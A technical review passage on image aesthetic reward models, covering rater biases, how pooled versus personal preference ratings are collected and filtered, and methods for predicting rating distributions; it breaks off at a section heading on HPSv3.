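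Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, found a similar pattern when they audited a later version of LAION's aesthetic predictor. They ran it on 81,444 artworks from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western art, and used a cut-off of 6.5 out of 10, which is common in computer vision research. Of the 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a French painter of cityscapes, 208 passed, compared with one of the 762 works by Picasso. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored 6 or higher.

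The choice of raters also matters, so disagreement between them can't be the whole explanation. Taylor and colleagues traced the predictor's training data through code repositories, a blog post and an unlisted video.

| Training data | Images | Median ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | 201 | Members of an English-language photo contest site |
| Simulacra | 146,372 | 1 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
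| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

In two of the three datasets, most images have a rating from just one person. The 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the Simulacra ratings. The model blends all these ratings, so its output is still a kind of average, but the people who rated most influence it most. LAION's founder also selected the model's design and the mix of datasets by looking at the results and choosing what he liked best. AVA's creators had published the full spread of votes for each photograph and noticed that photographs with widely spread votes were often unconventional, but the model was fitted only to the mean votes.

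Taylor and colleagues also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached 6.5, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None of the 13,054 images of Islamic art or the 6,191 from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania reached that score. Some of this probably reflects the medium, since many of the museum's low-scoring images show objects such as armour and musical instruments. The WikiArt comparison is fairer because it uses mostly paintings. Taylor and colleagues didn't retrain the predictor on other people's ratings, so it is plausible but unproven that these particular raters caused the pattern.

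### Biases that most raters share

Averaging over raters removes individual taste but keeps any habit most raters share. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, although two in each set were photographs. Some participants ranked by image quality and others by aesthetic preference, and everyone later rated how attractive each face was. Comparing only the two photographs in a set largely rules out differences in image quality, yet participants still tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher. They did so under both instructions, though less when ranking by quality.

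The effect was large enough to distort a leaderboard. When Mannering and colleagues simulated a contest between photographs and more attractive generated faces, the generated faces finished 124 Elo points ahead. When the photographs were more attractive, they led by only about 12 points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller.

Mannering and colleagues then edited 100 faces to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes one at a time, and scored the results with five preference models. For four of the models, "attractive" correlated with the score more strongly than any other attribute did, with correlations from 0.49 for MPS to 0.68 for HPSv2.1. The exception was ImageReward, for which the correlation was 0.30. This might be because its annotators' instructions put the least emphasis on personal preference.

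Because of this bias, optimizing an image for a higher score can make a face more attractive even when the prompt asks for the opposite. Mannering and colleagues asked for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the generator's starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. The average predicted attractiveness of one generator's faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. A personal reward model wouldn't necessarily fix this, because it would learn the same bias from each person's own rankings. Clearer instructions or a correction to the score might help. Adjusting HPSv3's scores for predicted attractiveness cut the correlation between the two from 0.33 to 0.09 on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5.

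Finished generators show a similar tendency. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, by Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), 550 people rated generated faces and photographs of real people. The prompts never mentioned looks, but raters found the faces from all 23 generators in the comparison more attractive on average than the photographs. Reward models may be only part of the reason, since the choice of training pictures could have the same effect.

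In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) also adjusted the starting noise to raise a score, and tested the effects on race and gender using three generators and several reward models. With PickScore, which was trained on the choices of people using a public image-generation website, the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe for work rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

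For race, they looked for starting noise that produced, for example, an Asian doctor from the prompt "a photo of a doctor", and then raised the score. Of the people who were not White at the start, the classifier labelled 89% as White after optimization with HPS, 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP. CLIP learned from captions, not preference ratings, so some of the shift probably comes from the networks these reward models are built on. The classifier uses a CLIP encoder and HPS is a fine-tuned CLIP, so the measurement may exaggerate the change for HPS. But Abdel Magid and colleagues found a matching bias without any optimization. Given sets of similar pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender, HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest on average, even for prompts containing words like "dishonest".

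### When a user asks for something unpopular

People sometimes want a picture that most raters would mark down, such as a blurry photograph or a gloomy room. Guo and colleagues took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model rewrite each one to include two to four such qualities. They generated one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption, then checked whether reward models gave the higher score to the picture that matched the rewritten caption. To identify that picture, they used a larger AI model that agreed well with human judges.

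| Model | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| BLIP (no preference training) | 96.5% |
| CLIP (no preference training) | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP, which only match images with text, did best, so the prompts weren't too hard to understand. HPSv3 did worse than chance. In a separate test with faces, when the prompt specified anger, HPSv3 scored the angry face above the happy one only 19% of the time.

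The results for photographs were similar. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs from AVA with apparently deliberate blur, grain or extreme exposure, and generated a clean picture of the same subject for each. HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15, even though the prompt described the photograph's style.

Pooling can't be the only cause, because PickScore was also trained on pooled choices and got 85% right. HPSv3's strict filter for agreement could be part of the cause, but the two models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

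### Treating minority choices as mistakes

Some developers want less of the minority's taste in the data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, argue that minority labels harm Diffusion-DPO, the version of DPO for diffusion models. These labels include both careless mistakes and sincere choices that most people wouldn't make. To illustrate the second kind, they showed 25 people two pictures for the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat, fantasy illustration". Eighteen preferred the left one, but the right one is labelled as preferred in Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore.

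To estimate the damage, they flipped random labels in Pick-a-Pic and trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the result. The generator's average ImageReward score was −0.15 before training and 0.16 after training on the original labels. With 20% of the labels flipped, it rose only to 0.00, about half the gain.

Their method, Adaptive-DPO, gives suspicious pairs less weight. It finds them using the generator itself. For each pair, let ℓ measure how much more the fine-tuned generator favours the labelled winner over the loser than the original generator did. The method calculates ℓ for M versions of the generator, which are the current one and smoothed copies from earlier in training, and then computes

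$$c = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma(\rho\,\ell_m), \qquad s = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (\ell_m - \bar{\ell})^2.$$

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model, ρ is a constant, and ℓ̄ is the average of the M values. The first measure, c, is close to 1 when the versions contradict the label. The second, s, is large when the versions differ, which tends to happen with pairs that are hard to learn. Their product is u, and the pair's training weight is 1/(1 + ku). For Stable Diffusion 1.5, k is 10, so a u of 0.1 halves the weight. The method also requires more confident predictions on pairs with a low u, but this adds little.

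On the original labels, Adaptive-DPO raised the ImageReward score on validation prompts from 0.16 to 0.43 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and from 0.87 to 0.95 for the larger SDXL. It also did better than replacing each label with a majority vote among the original label and four reward models, which reached 0.32. With 30% of the labels flipped, Adaptive-DPO reached 0.31, compared with −0.05 for ordinary Diffusion-DPO.

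These results show that the method handles random errors well, but it cannot distinguish errors from tastes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues call the two measures "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability", but neither uses any information about annotators. Suppose Ana always picks muted pictures and most people pick vivid ones. The generator learns from the majority to favour vivid pictures, and each of Ana's choices then contradicts it, just as an error would. Random flips don't test for this because Ana's choices follow a pattern. Zhang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real minority labels are distributed differently from their artificial ones.

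The evaluation can't settle the question either, because it relies on ImageReward, PickScore, HPS and an aesthetic predictor, which all reflect pooled taste. Ignoring Ana would probably raise these scores whether or not her choices were mistakes. A better test would be to ask people like Ana whether they still liked the results.

Because the method multiplies the two measures, a pair keeps its full weight if every version of the generator contradicts its label to the same degree, since s is then zero. The method can therefore miss a plain mistake while discounting a pair that people really disagree about.

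### What averages do well

An average is the best guess about someone the developer knows nothing about. For the Vienna paintings, one woman's ratings predicted another's with a correlation of only 0.19. By the same calculation, the average of 20 women's ratings would reach 0.39, close to the 0.43 that a perfect model of the mean could reach. The average is the safer choice until a personal model has learned enough about its user to predict their ratings better than the average does.

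Pooling many people's ratings is also an efficient way to learn shared taste, such as the common dislike of mangled hands. Guo and colleagues accept that a generator may reasonably follow general preferences by default, as long as it produces something different when a user asks for it.

Sometimes one model has to serve everyone, either because it can't identify its users or because a common standard matters more than personal preference, as with safety. Shirali and colleagues argue that the average reward across groups is then the natural target. They show that, under weak assumptions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the data, and unequal weights would need a strong justification. They object that DPO doesn't maximize this average.

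Averages and majority votes also protect against bad labels. If five people label a pair and each has a 20% chance of clicking the wrong picture, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. But if nobody makes a mistake and 20% of people prefer the other picture, a majority vote among five random raters records their preference in about 6% of pairs instead of 20%. The votes look the same in both cases, so a developer can tell mistakes from real preferences only by asking the same people again.

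## Collecting ratings that keep track of who gave them

To ask the same people again, a developer has to know who gave each rating. AVA includes the spread of votes for each photograph, but Kong, Shen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Photo Aesthetics Ranking Network with Attributes and Content Adaptation* that nobody can tell which votes came from the same person. Their own dataset, AADB, has only five ratings per photograph, but each comes with an anonymous code for the rater.

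The codes let Kong and colleagues pair photographs scored by the same person, so differences in harshness between raters didn't matter. Including these pairs in training improved their model's rankings. They could also test the model against each rater separately. A code takes almost no storage space, but a developer who leaves it out can't add it later.

### Fifteen ratings per picture or one

Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 ratings and hires 50 people to give 200 each. The table compares two ways of spending the money, assuming that two people's ratings correlate at 0.24.

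| | One rating per picture | 15 ratings per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 10,000 | 667 |
| Correlation of a picture's average rating with the average of a very large group | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Pictures that two raters have in common | 0 | about 57 |

Fifteen ratings of a picture give a fairly reliable average and a rough idea of the spread. If 40% of people would give the picture a 1, the share of 1s in a sample of 15 ratings has a standard error of 13 percentage points. Having several people rate the same pictures also shows which raters have similar tastes, so a model can use one person's ratings to help predict another's.

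One rating per picture covers 15 times as many subjects and styles, which helps a model of general taste. It still allows personal models, since each person rates 200 pictures. But measuring private taste also requires other people's ratings of the same pictures, and since there are none, the developer has to estimate them with another model. A compromise is to have all 50 people rate the same 40 pictures and use the other 8,000 ratings for new ones.

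The number of ratings per person also matters. *PVP* (2025), a dataset of images meant to persuade, limits each annotator to 54 images so that nobody has too much influence. That makes sense for an average but leaves few ratings for learning one person's taste and testing the result. *XPASS-VIS* (Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues, 2026) needs about 200 ratings from each test user for each kind of image: 100 to adapt the model, 50 to test it and the rest to decide when to stop training.

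Collecting many ratings per person can also make up for noise. In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) reanalysed a set of ratings in which 60 people each scored 5,500 faces, and seven of them scored every face twice. After Higashi removed each face's average score and each rater's tendency to score high or low, a single rating correlated at only 0.12 with its repeat. But across thousands of faces, the measured similarity between two raters' remaining preferences had a reliability of 0.975.

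The average number of ratings per rater can hide very uneven workloads. AADB's 190 raters gave about 260 ratings each on average, but 68 of them supplied 94% of the ratings.

### Scores or choices

Scoring 200 pictures also ranks them, which gives up to 19,900 pairwise comparisons, while making 200 choices between two pictures gives only 200. Scores are therefore an efficient way to learn one person's taste, if they use the scale consistently. A coarse scale produces many ties, while a slider produces false preferences, because a person may mean the same thing by 61 and 63.

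Asking people to choose between two pictures suits small differences between similar pictures. Plohotnuk, Panshin and colleagues (2025), in *DEAR*, took 5,000 photographs, each in six versions with different colours and contrast, and asked people which of two versions they preferred. Each pair got 25 votes, and people could call the two equal. Allowing ties distinguishes pairs that people disagree about from pairs where nobody has a preference, which a forced choice can't do. But 13,648 people took part and the most active 20% did 60% of the work, so most participants left too few votes for a personal model.

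Choices by real users are plentiful but hard to compare between users. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected them through a web app for generating pictures. The data includes user IDs, but Maerten and colleagues note that it was not designed for studying individual users. People mostly judge pictures from their own prompts, so two users will rarely have judged the same pair. Their choices also depend on what they had in mind when they wrote the prompt.

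### Repeats, personal details and the choice of pictures

Repeating some pictures helps separate private taste from noise and takes few ratings. If 50 people each rated 20 repeats, that would use 1,000 of the 10,000 ratings. In *Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment with Rich Attributes*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2022) included five repeated pictures in every 80-picture session for PARA, a dataset of rated photographs.

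Personal details, such as age or experience with art, let a model make a first guess about someone who hasn't rated anything. They also show whose taste an average represents. Evidence on how much they help is mixed. *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches to Computational Image Aesthetics* (Chen, Strafforello and colleagues, 2025) identifies education and experience with photography and art as key factors in aesthetic differences. In *LAPIS* (2025), which introduced a dataset of rated artworks, two existing models predicted less well without certain personal details. Higashi condensed each LAPIS rater's scores into four numbers, which explained over 80% of the variation in how much raters preferred abstract art but didn't predict their age, sex or interest in art. A few dozen of a person's ratings are probably more useful to a model than their answers to a questionnaire.

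The choice of pictures affects what researchers can learn from the ratings. DEAR uses several versions of the same photograph, which removes most of the effect of the subject. AVA's votes come from themed contests, and *Predicting beauty, liking, and aesthetic quality* (Bartho, Thoemmes and Redies, 2023) notes that a photograph may score well because it plays on the theme in a funny way. Yang and colleagues added about 3,000 pictures of clearly known quality to balance PARA's scores, so PARA may understate how much people disagree about pictures of similar quality.

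### The main datasets

The table covers the datasets researchers use most to study individual taste, with AVA for comparison. PAMELA is the set of generated pictures that Maerten and colleagues collected. Some of the per-person figures are averages, calculated by dividing a total by the number of people.

| Dataset | Images | Raters | Ratings per image | Ratings per person | Known about each rater |
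|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,000 | about 25,000 | about 210 | cannot be linked | nothing; members of a photo contest site |
| AADB | 10,000 | 190 | 5 | about 260, very uneven | code only |
| FLICKR-AES | about 40,000 | 210 | about 5 | about 950 | code only |
| REAL-CUR | 2,870 | 14 | 1 | about 205 | each person rated their own photo album |
| PARA | 31,220 | 438 | about 26 | about 1,840 | age, gender, education, personality, experience with art and photography |
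| LAPIS | 11,723 | 547 to 578 | about 24 | median 479 | age, gender, nationality, education, interest in art |
| XPASS-Vis | 6,526 | 129 | about 13 | about 680 | age, gender, nationality, education, personality, interests |
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | over 2 million | about 5,000 | about 2 | about 200 choices | code only |
| PIP | 300,000 | 3,115 | 1 | about 96 | code and history |
| PAMELA | 5,077 | about 200 | about 15 | about 365 | age, gender, nationality |

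Published comparisons of these datasets contain errors. Maerten and colleagues list 9.7 million ratings for PARA, a figure from Yang and colleagues that counts every label, including those for lighting and emotion. PARA has about 807,000 aesthetic scores. Maerten and colleagues also list 255,000 ratings for AVA, but that is its number of images, and it has over 50 million ratings. This report takes AVA's number of raters and all the Pick-a-Pic v2 and PIP figures from the same comparison, so those deserve some caution.

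Chen and colleagues count 578 raters in LAPIS, *Undertone* (2026) counts 567 in a cleaned release, Higashi found 555 in the public files, and Hayashi and colleagues list 547. Accuracy figures from different versions may therefore cover slightly different groups of raters.

Averages also hide variation within datasets. *Personalised aesthetics with residual adapters* (2019) reports that each photograph in FLICKR-AES was rated by between 1 and 48 people.

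### How quality control can delete taste

Some raters click at random to get paid, so every large project needs a way to find them. A common method is to remove raters whose scores don't match the majority's. This catches random clickers but also anyone with unusual taste.

In LAPIS, Higashi found that raters differed most in how much they preferred abstract or figurative art, and that 28% of them leaned the opposite way from the group as a whole. These preferences were consistent. When Higashi split the artworks into two halves, raters' preferences for abstract art in one half correlated at 0.96 with those in the other. About 10% of raters had an overall pattern of preferences that ran against the group's. A rule that dropped everyone who disagreed with the average would remove many of these people and make taste look more uniform than it is.

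Trimming extreme scores has a similar effect within a single picture. Suppose 13 people give a picture a 2 and two who love it give it a 5. The mean is 2.4 and the standard deviation is about 1, so a rule that discards scores more than two standard deviations from the mean deletes both fives. The picture now looks as if everyone mildly dislikes it. A model trained on the spread can't learn that some people love the picture, and a personal model loses what may be the most useful rating from each of those two people.

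Checking whether raters are consistent with themselves avoids this problem, because people with unusual but steady tastes pass. Plohotnuk and colleagues used another check that doesn't depend on taste. Every page included a pair of nearly identical pictures, and an attentive person should have no strong preference between them.

Yang and colleagues used both approaches: each PARA session contained the five repeats and five "standard" pictures that already had scores. Standard pictures work well when they have visible defects that nearly everyone marks down. If a session fails because the rater dislikes a picture that earlier raters liked, the check removes a difference in taste from the data.

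Agreement between raters is also a poor measure of data quality, because honest people with very different tastes would fail an agreement test. Kong and colleagues found statistically significant agreement in 98% of AADB's batches of ten photographs and concluded that the ratings were reliable. Their result shows that the raters weren't all clicking at random.

### XPASS-Vis from recruitment to results

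XPASS-Vis is a good example to follow for this kind of work because the same people rated three kinds of image and rated some of each kind again. Hayashi and colleagues recruited 125 people through their institute's mailing list. Nearly 70% were men, so they hired 20 more women through an agency. The dataset contains 2,345 artworks from LAPIS, 2,082 fashion photographs and, as landscapes, 2,099 one-minute videos of walks in 101 countries.

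Each person got one of ten sets, with about 230 artworks, 210 fashion photographs and 210 videos. They gave each item an overall score from 1 to 7 and rated nine emotions, such as nostalgia. The work took about 15 hours over two weeks. Hayashi and colleagues alternated between the three kinds of item in blocks of about 30 to keep people's standards steady. Twelve randomly chosen items of each kind appeared twice.

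They then removed 16 of the 145 people for breaking at least one of these rules in any of the three domains:

- The average gap between a person's two scores for repeated items could not be more than 2.5 standard deviations above the group's mean.
- The share of items that received the person's most common score had the same limit. Someone who gives everything a 4 repeats perfectly, so the repeats alone wouldn't catch this.
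- No more than 20% of answers could take under 10 seconds for a picture or 30 seconds for a video.

They also deleted 3,254 answers that were too fast, which left 87,836 ratings.

None of these rules compares a person's opinions with anyone else's, but they aren't perfectly neutral. Someone who uses the whole scale can have larger gaps between repeat ratings than someone who uses only 3 to 5, even if both rank the pictures equally consistently. Dividing the gap by the person's own spread of scores would correct for this. Twelve repeats also give only a rough estimate of one person's consistency. If the true retest correlation is 0.58, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.2.

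| | Art | Fashion | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Retest correlation | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Pooled model's correlation with one person's ratings | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Best personal model's correlation | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Dividing agreement by the retest correlation suggests that people shared about 40% of the stable differences in liking for art and landscapes, and about a third for fashion. The estimate is rough because the agreement figure also counts it as disagreement when one person gives higher ratings overall than another. Vessel and colleagues found far more agreement about landscapes than about art. That gap may be absent here because videos of ordinary walks are less uniformly attractive than scenic views.

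The square root of the agreement gives a rough ceiling for a model of the average, which is 0.49 for art, 0.44 for fashion and 0.48 for landscapes. Higashi later measured how well other raters' averages predicted each person and got 0.48, 0.43 and 0.48, respectively. The pooled model is already close to this limit for art and landscapes, so a better pooled model would gain little on either. For personal models, the rough ceiling is the square root of the retest correlation, about 0.76, so they could still improve a lot.

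Hayashi and colleagues mainly studied whether a person's taste carries over from one kind of image to another. They trained a personal model on ratings of one kind, including 100 from that person, and tested it on another kind for which it had no ratings. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.145 with the person's ratings. They then used unrated images of the second kind to make the model's internal descriptions of the two kinds more alike, which raised the correlation to 0.28. That is about 60% of the 0.47 reached by models trained on the second kind. None of the personal details they tested consistently predicted who benefited.

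They take this as evidence that taste partly carries over, but the 0.28 could come mostly from shared taste. The chatbot GPT-5.4 reached 0.275 without seeing any ratings, using only the picture and the person's questionnaire answers. A more direct test would give the adapted model a different person's ratings and measure how far its accuracy falls.

Higashi's reanalysis offers better evidence. Pairs of raters who agreed more about one kind of image also tended to agree more about the others, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.46. Raters who followed the majority on one kind of image also tended to do so on the others, so part of the correlation may come from people with conventional taste, who agree with one another about most images.

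### Whose taste the ratings represent

Nearly all the XPASS-Vis raters were Japanese or Chinese, and 84.5% had a university degree. Higashi tested how much this matters by comparing them with the LAPIS raters, who had scored the same artworks. A model that adjusted to each person after 100 ratings had a correlation 0.123 higher than a pooled model's for the LAPIS raters, but only 0.028 higher for the XPASS-Vis raters. When Higashi cut LAPIS to a similar size, the gain was still at least 0.093. The two groups differed in culture, age, recruitment and rating scale, so the cause isn't clear. But a developer who tested personalization only on the XPASS-Vis raters would have concluded that it hardly helps with art.

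*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVE, a dataset designed around groups of raters, who judged how harmful 1,000 generated pictures and their prompts were. The raters came from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities. After quality checks, 637 people remained, about 20 in each group. Each person rated only about 50 pictures, but every picture got 20 to 30 ratings from across the groups.

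This design can show whose objections an average would hide. In simulated reviews, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged for bias 24 to 28 pictures that everyone else would probably have passed. But 50 ratings are few for a personal model, and group membership is a weak substitute for more ratings from the same person. The probability that women gave a higher harm score than men was only 0.55. Black raters, the most cohesive of the broad groups, agreed with one another 12% more than with outsiders.

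Overall agreement in DIVE was 0.24, but Rastogi and colleagues favoured pictures that had divided earlier reviewers, so this figure doesn't describe generated pictures in general. Two of their choices would also suit studies of taste. They asked raters separately how harmful they found a picture and how harmful others would find it, which helps separate personal opinions from guesses about the majority. They published the ratings of people who failed attention checks but left them out of the main results, so other researchers can check what the exclusions changed.

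### Privacy

The features that make a dataset useful for personalization also make its raters easier to identify. XPASS-Vis has one Korean participant. Anyone who knew that this person had taken part could probably find their personality scores and hundreds of their ratings, even without a name. Publishing broad categories instead of exact details reduces this risk without making a model's predictions much worse. Hayashi and colleagues' own models used five age ranges instead of exact ages.

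Researchers have dealt with the risk in different ways. Yang and colleagues let participants withdraw and have their ratings deleted, and they share PARA only with people who apply for it. The XPASS-Vis files require a password. Higashi published code and group results but not the raters' taste profiles, because employers could misuse them in hiring and others could use them for surveillance. A developer of a personal reward model has a harder problem, because the product has to store a profile for every user.

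## Predicting the spread of ratings instead of the mean

A developer who predicts the spread of a group's ratings doesn't need to store anyone's profile. The model can predict that people will disagree about a picture, but not whether a particular user will like it.

### Three things researchers call a distribution

Several recent reward models output a distribution over scores, but they learn it from different kinds of data.

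| Distribution | Typical training data | What makes it wide |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram of ratings | Many people's scores for each picture | People gave different scores |
| Bell curve around a hidden score | Choices between two pictures | The model has trouble predicting choices that involve the picture |
| Probabilities of score words, such as "good" | Often one score per picture | The model is unsure which word fits |

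Only the histogram directly records disagreement. The other two can be wide because a picture is unlike anything in the training data, even if everyone would give it a 4. They can also be narrow for a picture people disagree about, for example if the training labels are majority votes.

Even a histogram of ratings reflects more than taste. In the Vienna study, the women's scores for the same painting also differed because some women scored everything higher and because of error. Based on the study's variance components, private taste made up 57% of the variance in scores for a painting and 48% for a face. A developer who knows who gave each rating can remove differences in harshness by subtracting each rater's average before building the histogram.

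### Learning the histogram

*NIMA* (Talebi and Milanfar, 2017) trained an early and influential model of this kind on AVA, the dataset of contest photographs with about 200 ratings each. It took networks that already recognised objects and replaced their last layer with one that outputs a probability for each score from 1 to 10.

The usual loss for such a network is cross-entropy, which ignores the order of the scores and depends only on the probabilities the network gives to the scores people chose. Suppose everyone gives a picture a 5 on a five-point scale, and two models each put only 10% on 5. The first puts the remaining 90% on 4, and the second puts it on 1. Both have the same cross-entropy, although the first is nearly right.

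Talebi and Milanfar used the earth mover's distance instead. It treats a histogram as piles of earth and measures how much earth has to move, and how far, to turn one histogram into another. For N ordered scores it is

$$\text{EMD}(p, q) = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} |P_k - Q_k|^r\right)^{1/r},$$

where P and Q are running totals, so P at k is the share of ratings at or below score k. With r = 2, the model that puts 90% on 4 is at a distance of 0.40 from the true ratings, and the model that puts 90% on 1 is at 0.80.

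The distance also separates pictures with the same mean. The table compares a picture that splits its raters with one that everybody rates 3.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split picture: share of ratings | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Split picture: running total | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Unanimous picture: share of ratings | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unanimous picture: running total | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
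| Gap between running totals | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.82. Dividing by 5 gives 0.164, and the square root is 0.405. Both pictures have a mean of 3, so a loss that compares only means would be zero. Talebi and Milanfar trained with r = 2 because it is easier to optimize, but they reported results with r = 1, which gives 0.36 for this pair.

Their best network predicted means far better than spreads. On test photographs, the correlation between predicted and real values was 0.636 for means but only 0.233 for standard deviations. One likely reason is that spreads vary little in AVA. The average standard deviation is 1.43 and about half the photographs are above 1.4, so a network can get close to most histograms by predicting the right mean and a typical spread.

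Applications of the score also left out the spread. Talebi and Milanfar had the network score 726 versions of a photograph with different detail, shadow and brightness, and kept the highest-scoring one. *Learned Perceptual Image Enhancement* (2017) then trained an image-enhancing network, using the same kind of model to score its output. That score is the mean of the predicted histogram, so a picture that divided raters would count as equally good as one they agreed on if the means were the same.

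### Predicting which pictures divide people

Some researchers predict disagreement as a quantity of its own. Jang, Lee and Lee (2022), in *Modeling, Quantifying, and Predicting Subjectivity of Image Aesthetics*, wanted a measure that is easier to interpret than a standard deviation. They rescale a photograph's ratings to run from 0 to 1 and fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve whose height at x is proportional to

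$$x^{\alpha-1}(1-x)^{\beta-1}.$$

They then turn α and β into three numbers that add up to 1:

$$b = \frac{\alpha - 1}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad d = \frac{\beta-1}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

Jang and colleagues interpret these as the probabilities that the photograph is definitely pleasing, definitely unpleasing and uncertain, and they call u "aesthetic uncertainty". For a photograph with a mean rating of 5.5 on AVA's scale, u is about 0.2 if the standard deviation is 1.4 and about 0.5 if it is 2.

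The measure reaches 1 when the ratings are spread evenly over the scale. A beta curve that matched the split picture in the table would need α and β below 1, which would push u above 1 and make b and d negative. The measure therefore works only for ratings with a single peak. Jang and colleagues tested this assumption statistically and found that the ratings had a single peak for about 95% of AVA's photographs.

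A histogram with a single peak can still come from two groups of raters. Suppose half the raters give scores that average 4.5, the other half average 6.5, and each half has a standard deviation of 1. Together their scores form one broad peak with a standard deviation of 1.41, about the same as for a typical AVA photograph. A developer can't tell from the histogram whether the ratings came from two groups with different tastes or one group with a lot of noise.

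Jang and colleagues predicted u by training networks to output the histogram and the two shape parameters together, with a penalty when the histogram and the parameters disagreed. With the best of their four network designs, this raised the correlation between predicted and actual values from 0.28 to 0.33 for u and from 0.29 to 0.33 for the standard deviation. The easiest measure of spread to predict was the histogram's distance from a flat one, with a correlation of 0.41. The same network's correlation for mean ratings was 0.72.

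With a correlation of 0.33, even the best possible rescaling of the predictions would cut the typical error by only about 6% compared with giving every photograph the same standard deviation. Too few raters can't be the main explanation, because with 200 ratings, chance would move a photograph's standard deviation by about 0.06 on average, and the networks' predictions were off by about 0.15. Either photographs give few visible clues about how much people will disagree about them, or these networks missed those clues.

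### From a rating spread to a choice of words

Newer scoring models are often built on language models that accept images. These models output words or parts of words, called tokens, so developers have to turn ratings into words for training. Q-Align divides the scale from 1 to 5 into five equal intervals, labelled "bad", "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent". It learns to complete a sentence about the picture with the label of the interval that contains the mean rating.

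Rounding loses information. You, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Regress Accurate Image Quality Scores*, give the example of two pictures with means of 3.38 and 3.49. Q-Align's labels for them are "fair" and "good", because the border is at 3.4. Their own model, DeQA-Score, learns a soft label, which is a probability for each of the five words. They draw a bell curve with the mean and standard deviation of the human ratings, measure the area around each whole number, and adjust the areas slightly so that they add up to 1 and have the right mean. A picture with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8 gets this label:

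| bad | poor | fair | good | excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |

Training adjusts the model until its probabilities for the five words are close to the label. The mean of the resulting distribution is the model's score, and the standard deviation is the predicted spread.

The bell curve comes from real ratings, but it reflects disagreement only through their mean and standard deviation. *Revisiting MLLM Based Image Quality Assessment* (2025) points out that the bell curve only approximates the ratings and that cutting it into five pieces adds more error. The approximation fails badly for the split picture. Nobody gave that picture a 3, but a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, cut up and rescaled in this way, puts about 26% on "fair", more than on any other word.

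You and colleagues also train the model on pairs of pictures from the same dataset, using the formula

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu_A - \mu_B, \qquad s^2 = \sigma_B^2 + \sigma_A^2,$$

where Φ is the running total of the standard bell curve. If two pictures have means of 3.5 and 3 and standard deviations of 0.8, A wins with a probability of 0.67. The formula treats the two scores as unrelated, as if different people had given them. One person who rates both pictures harshly or generously shifts both scores together, so the share of people who prefer A is probably higher.

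DeQA-Score's predicted distributions were much closer to human ratings than Q-Align's. On KonIQ, a set of everyday photographs, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match, was 0.014 for DeQA-Score and 0.415 for Q-Align. On a set of AI-generated pictures that neither model had trained on, it was 0.177 and 0.558. But Q-Align is a weak baseline here, because it is trained to put nearly all the probability on one word. You et al. don't compare DeQA-Score with a model that predicts the right mean and the same spread for every picture. Such a model might do well, since the average standard deviation was between 15% and 22% of the score range in each of DeQA-Score's three main training datasets.

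The gains in predicting mean scores may not depend on disagreement either. Another dataset, PIPAL, came without standard deviations, so You and colleagues gave every picture a made-up one equal to 20% of the range. Training on PIPAL still raised the correlation with its mean scores from 0.50 to 0.72. Keeping Q-Align's single word and adding a second for how much raters disagreed brought no consistent improvement. Soft labels may therefore improve predictions of the mean mainly by avoiding rounding. These datasets also mostly measure technical quality, such as blur and compression, which people have less reason to disagree about than beauty.

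### HPSv3's bell curves

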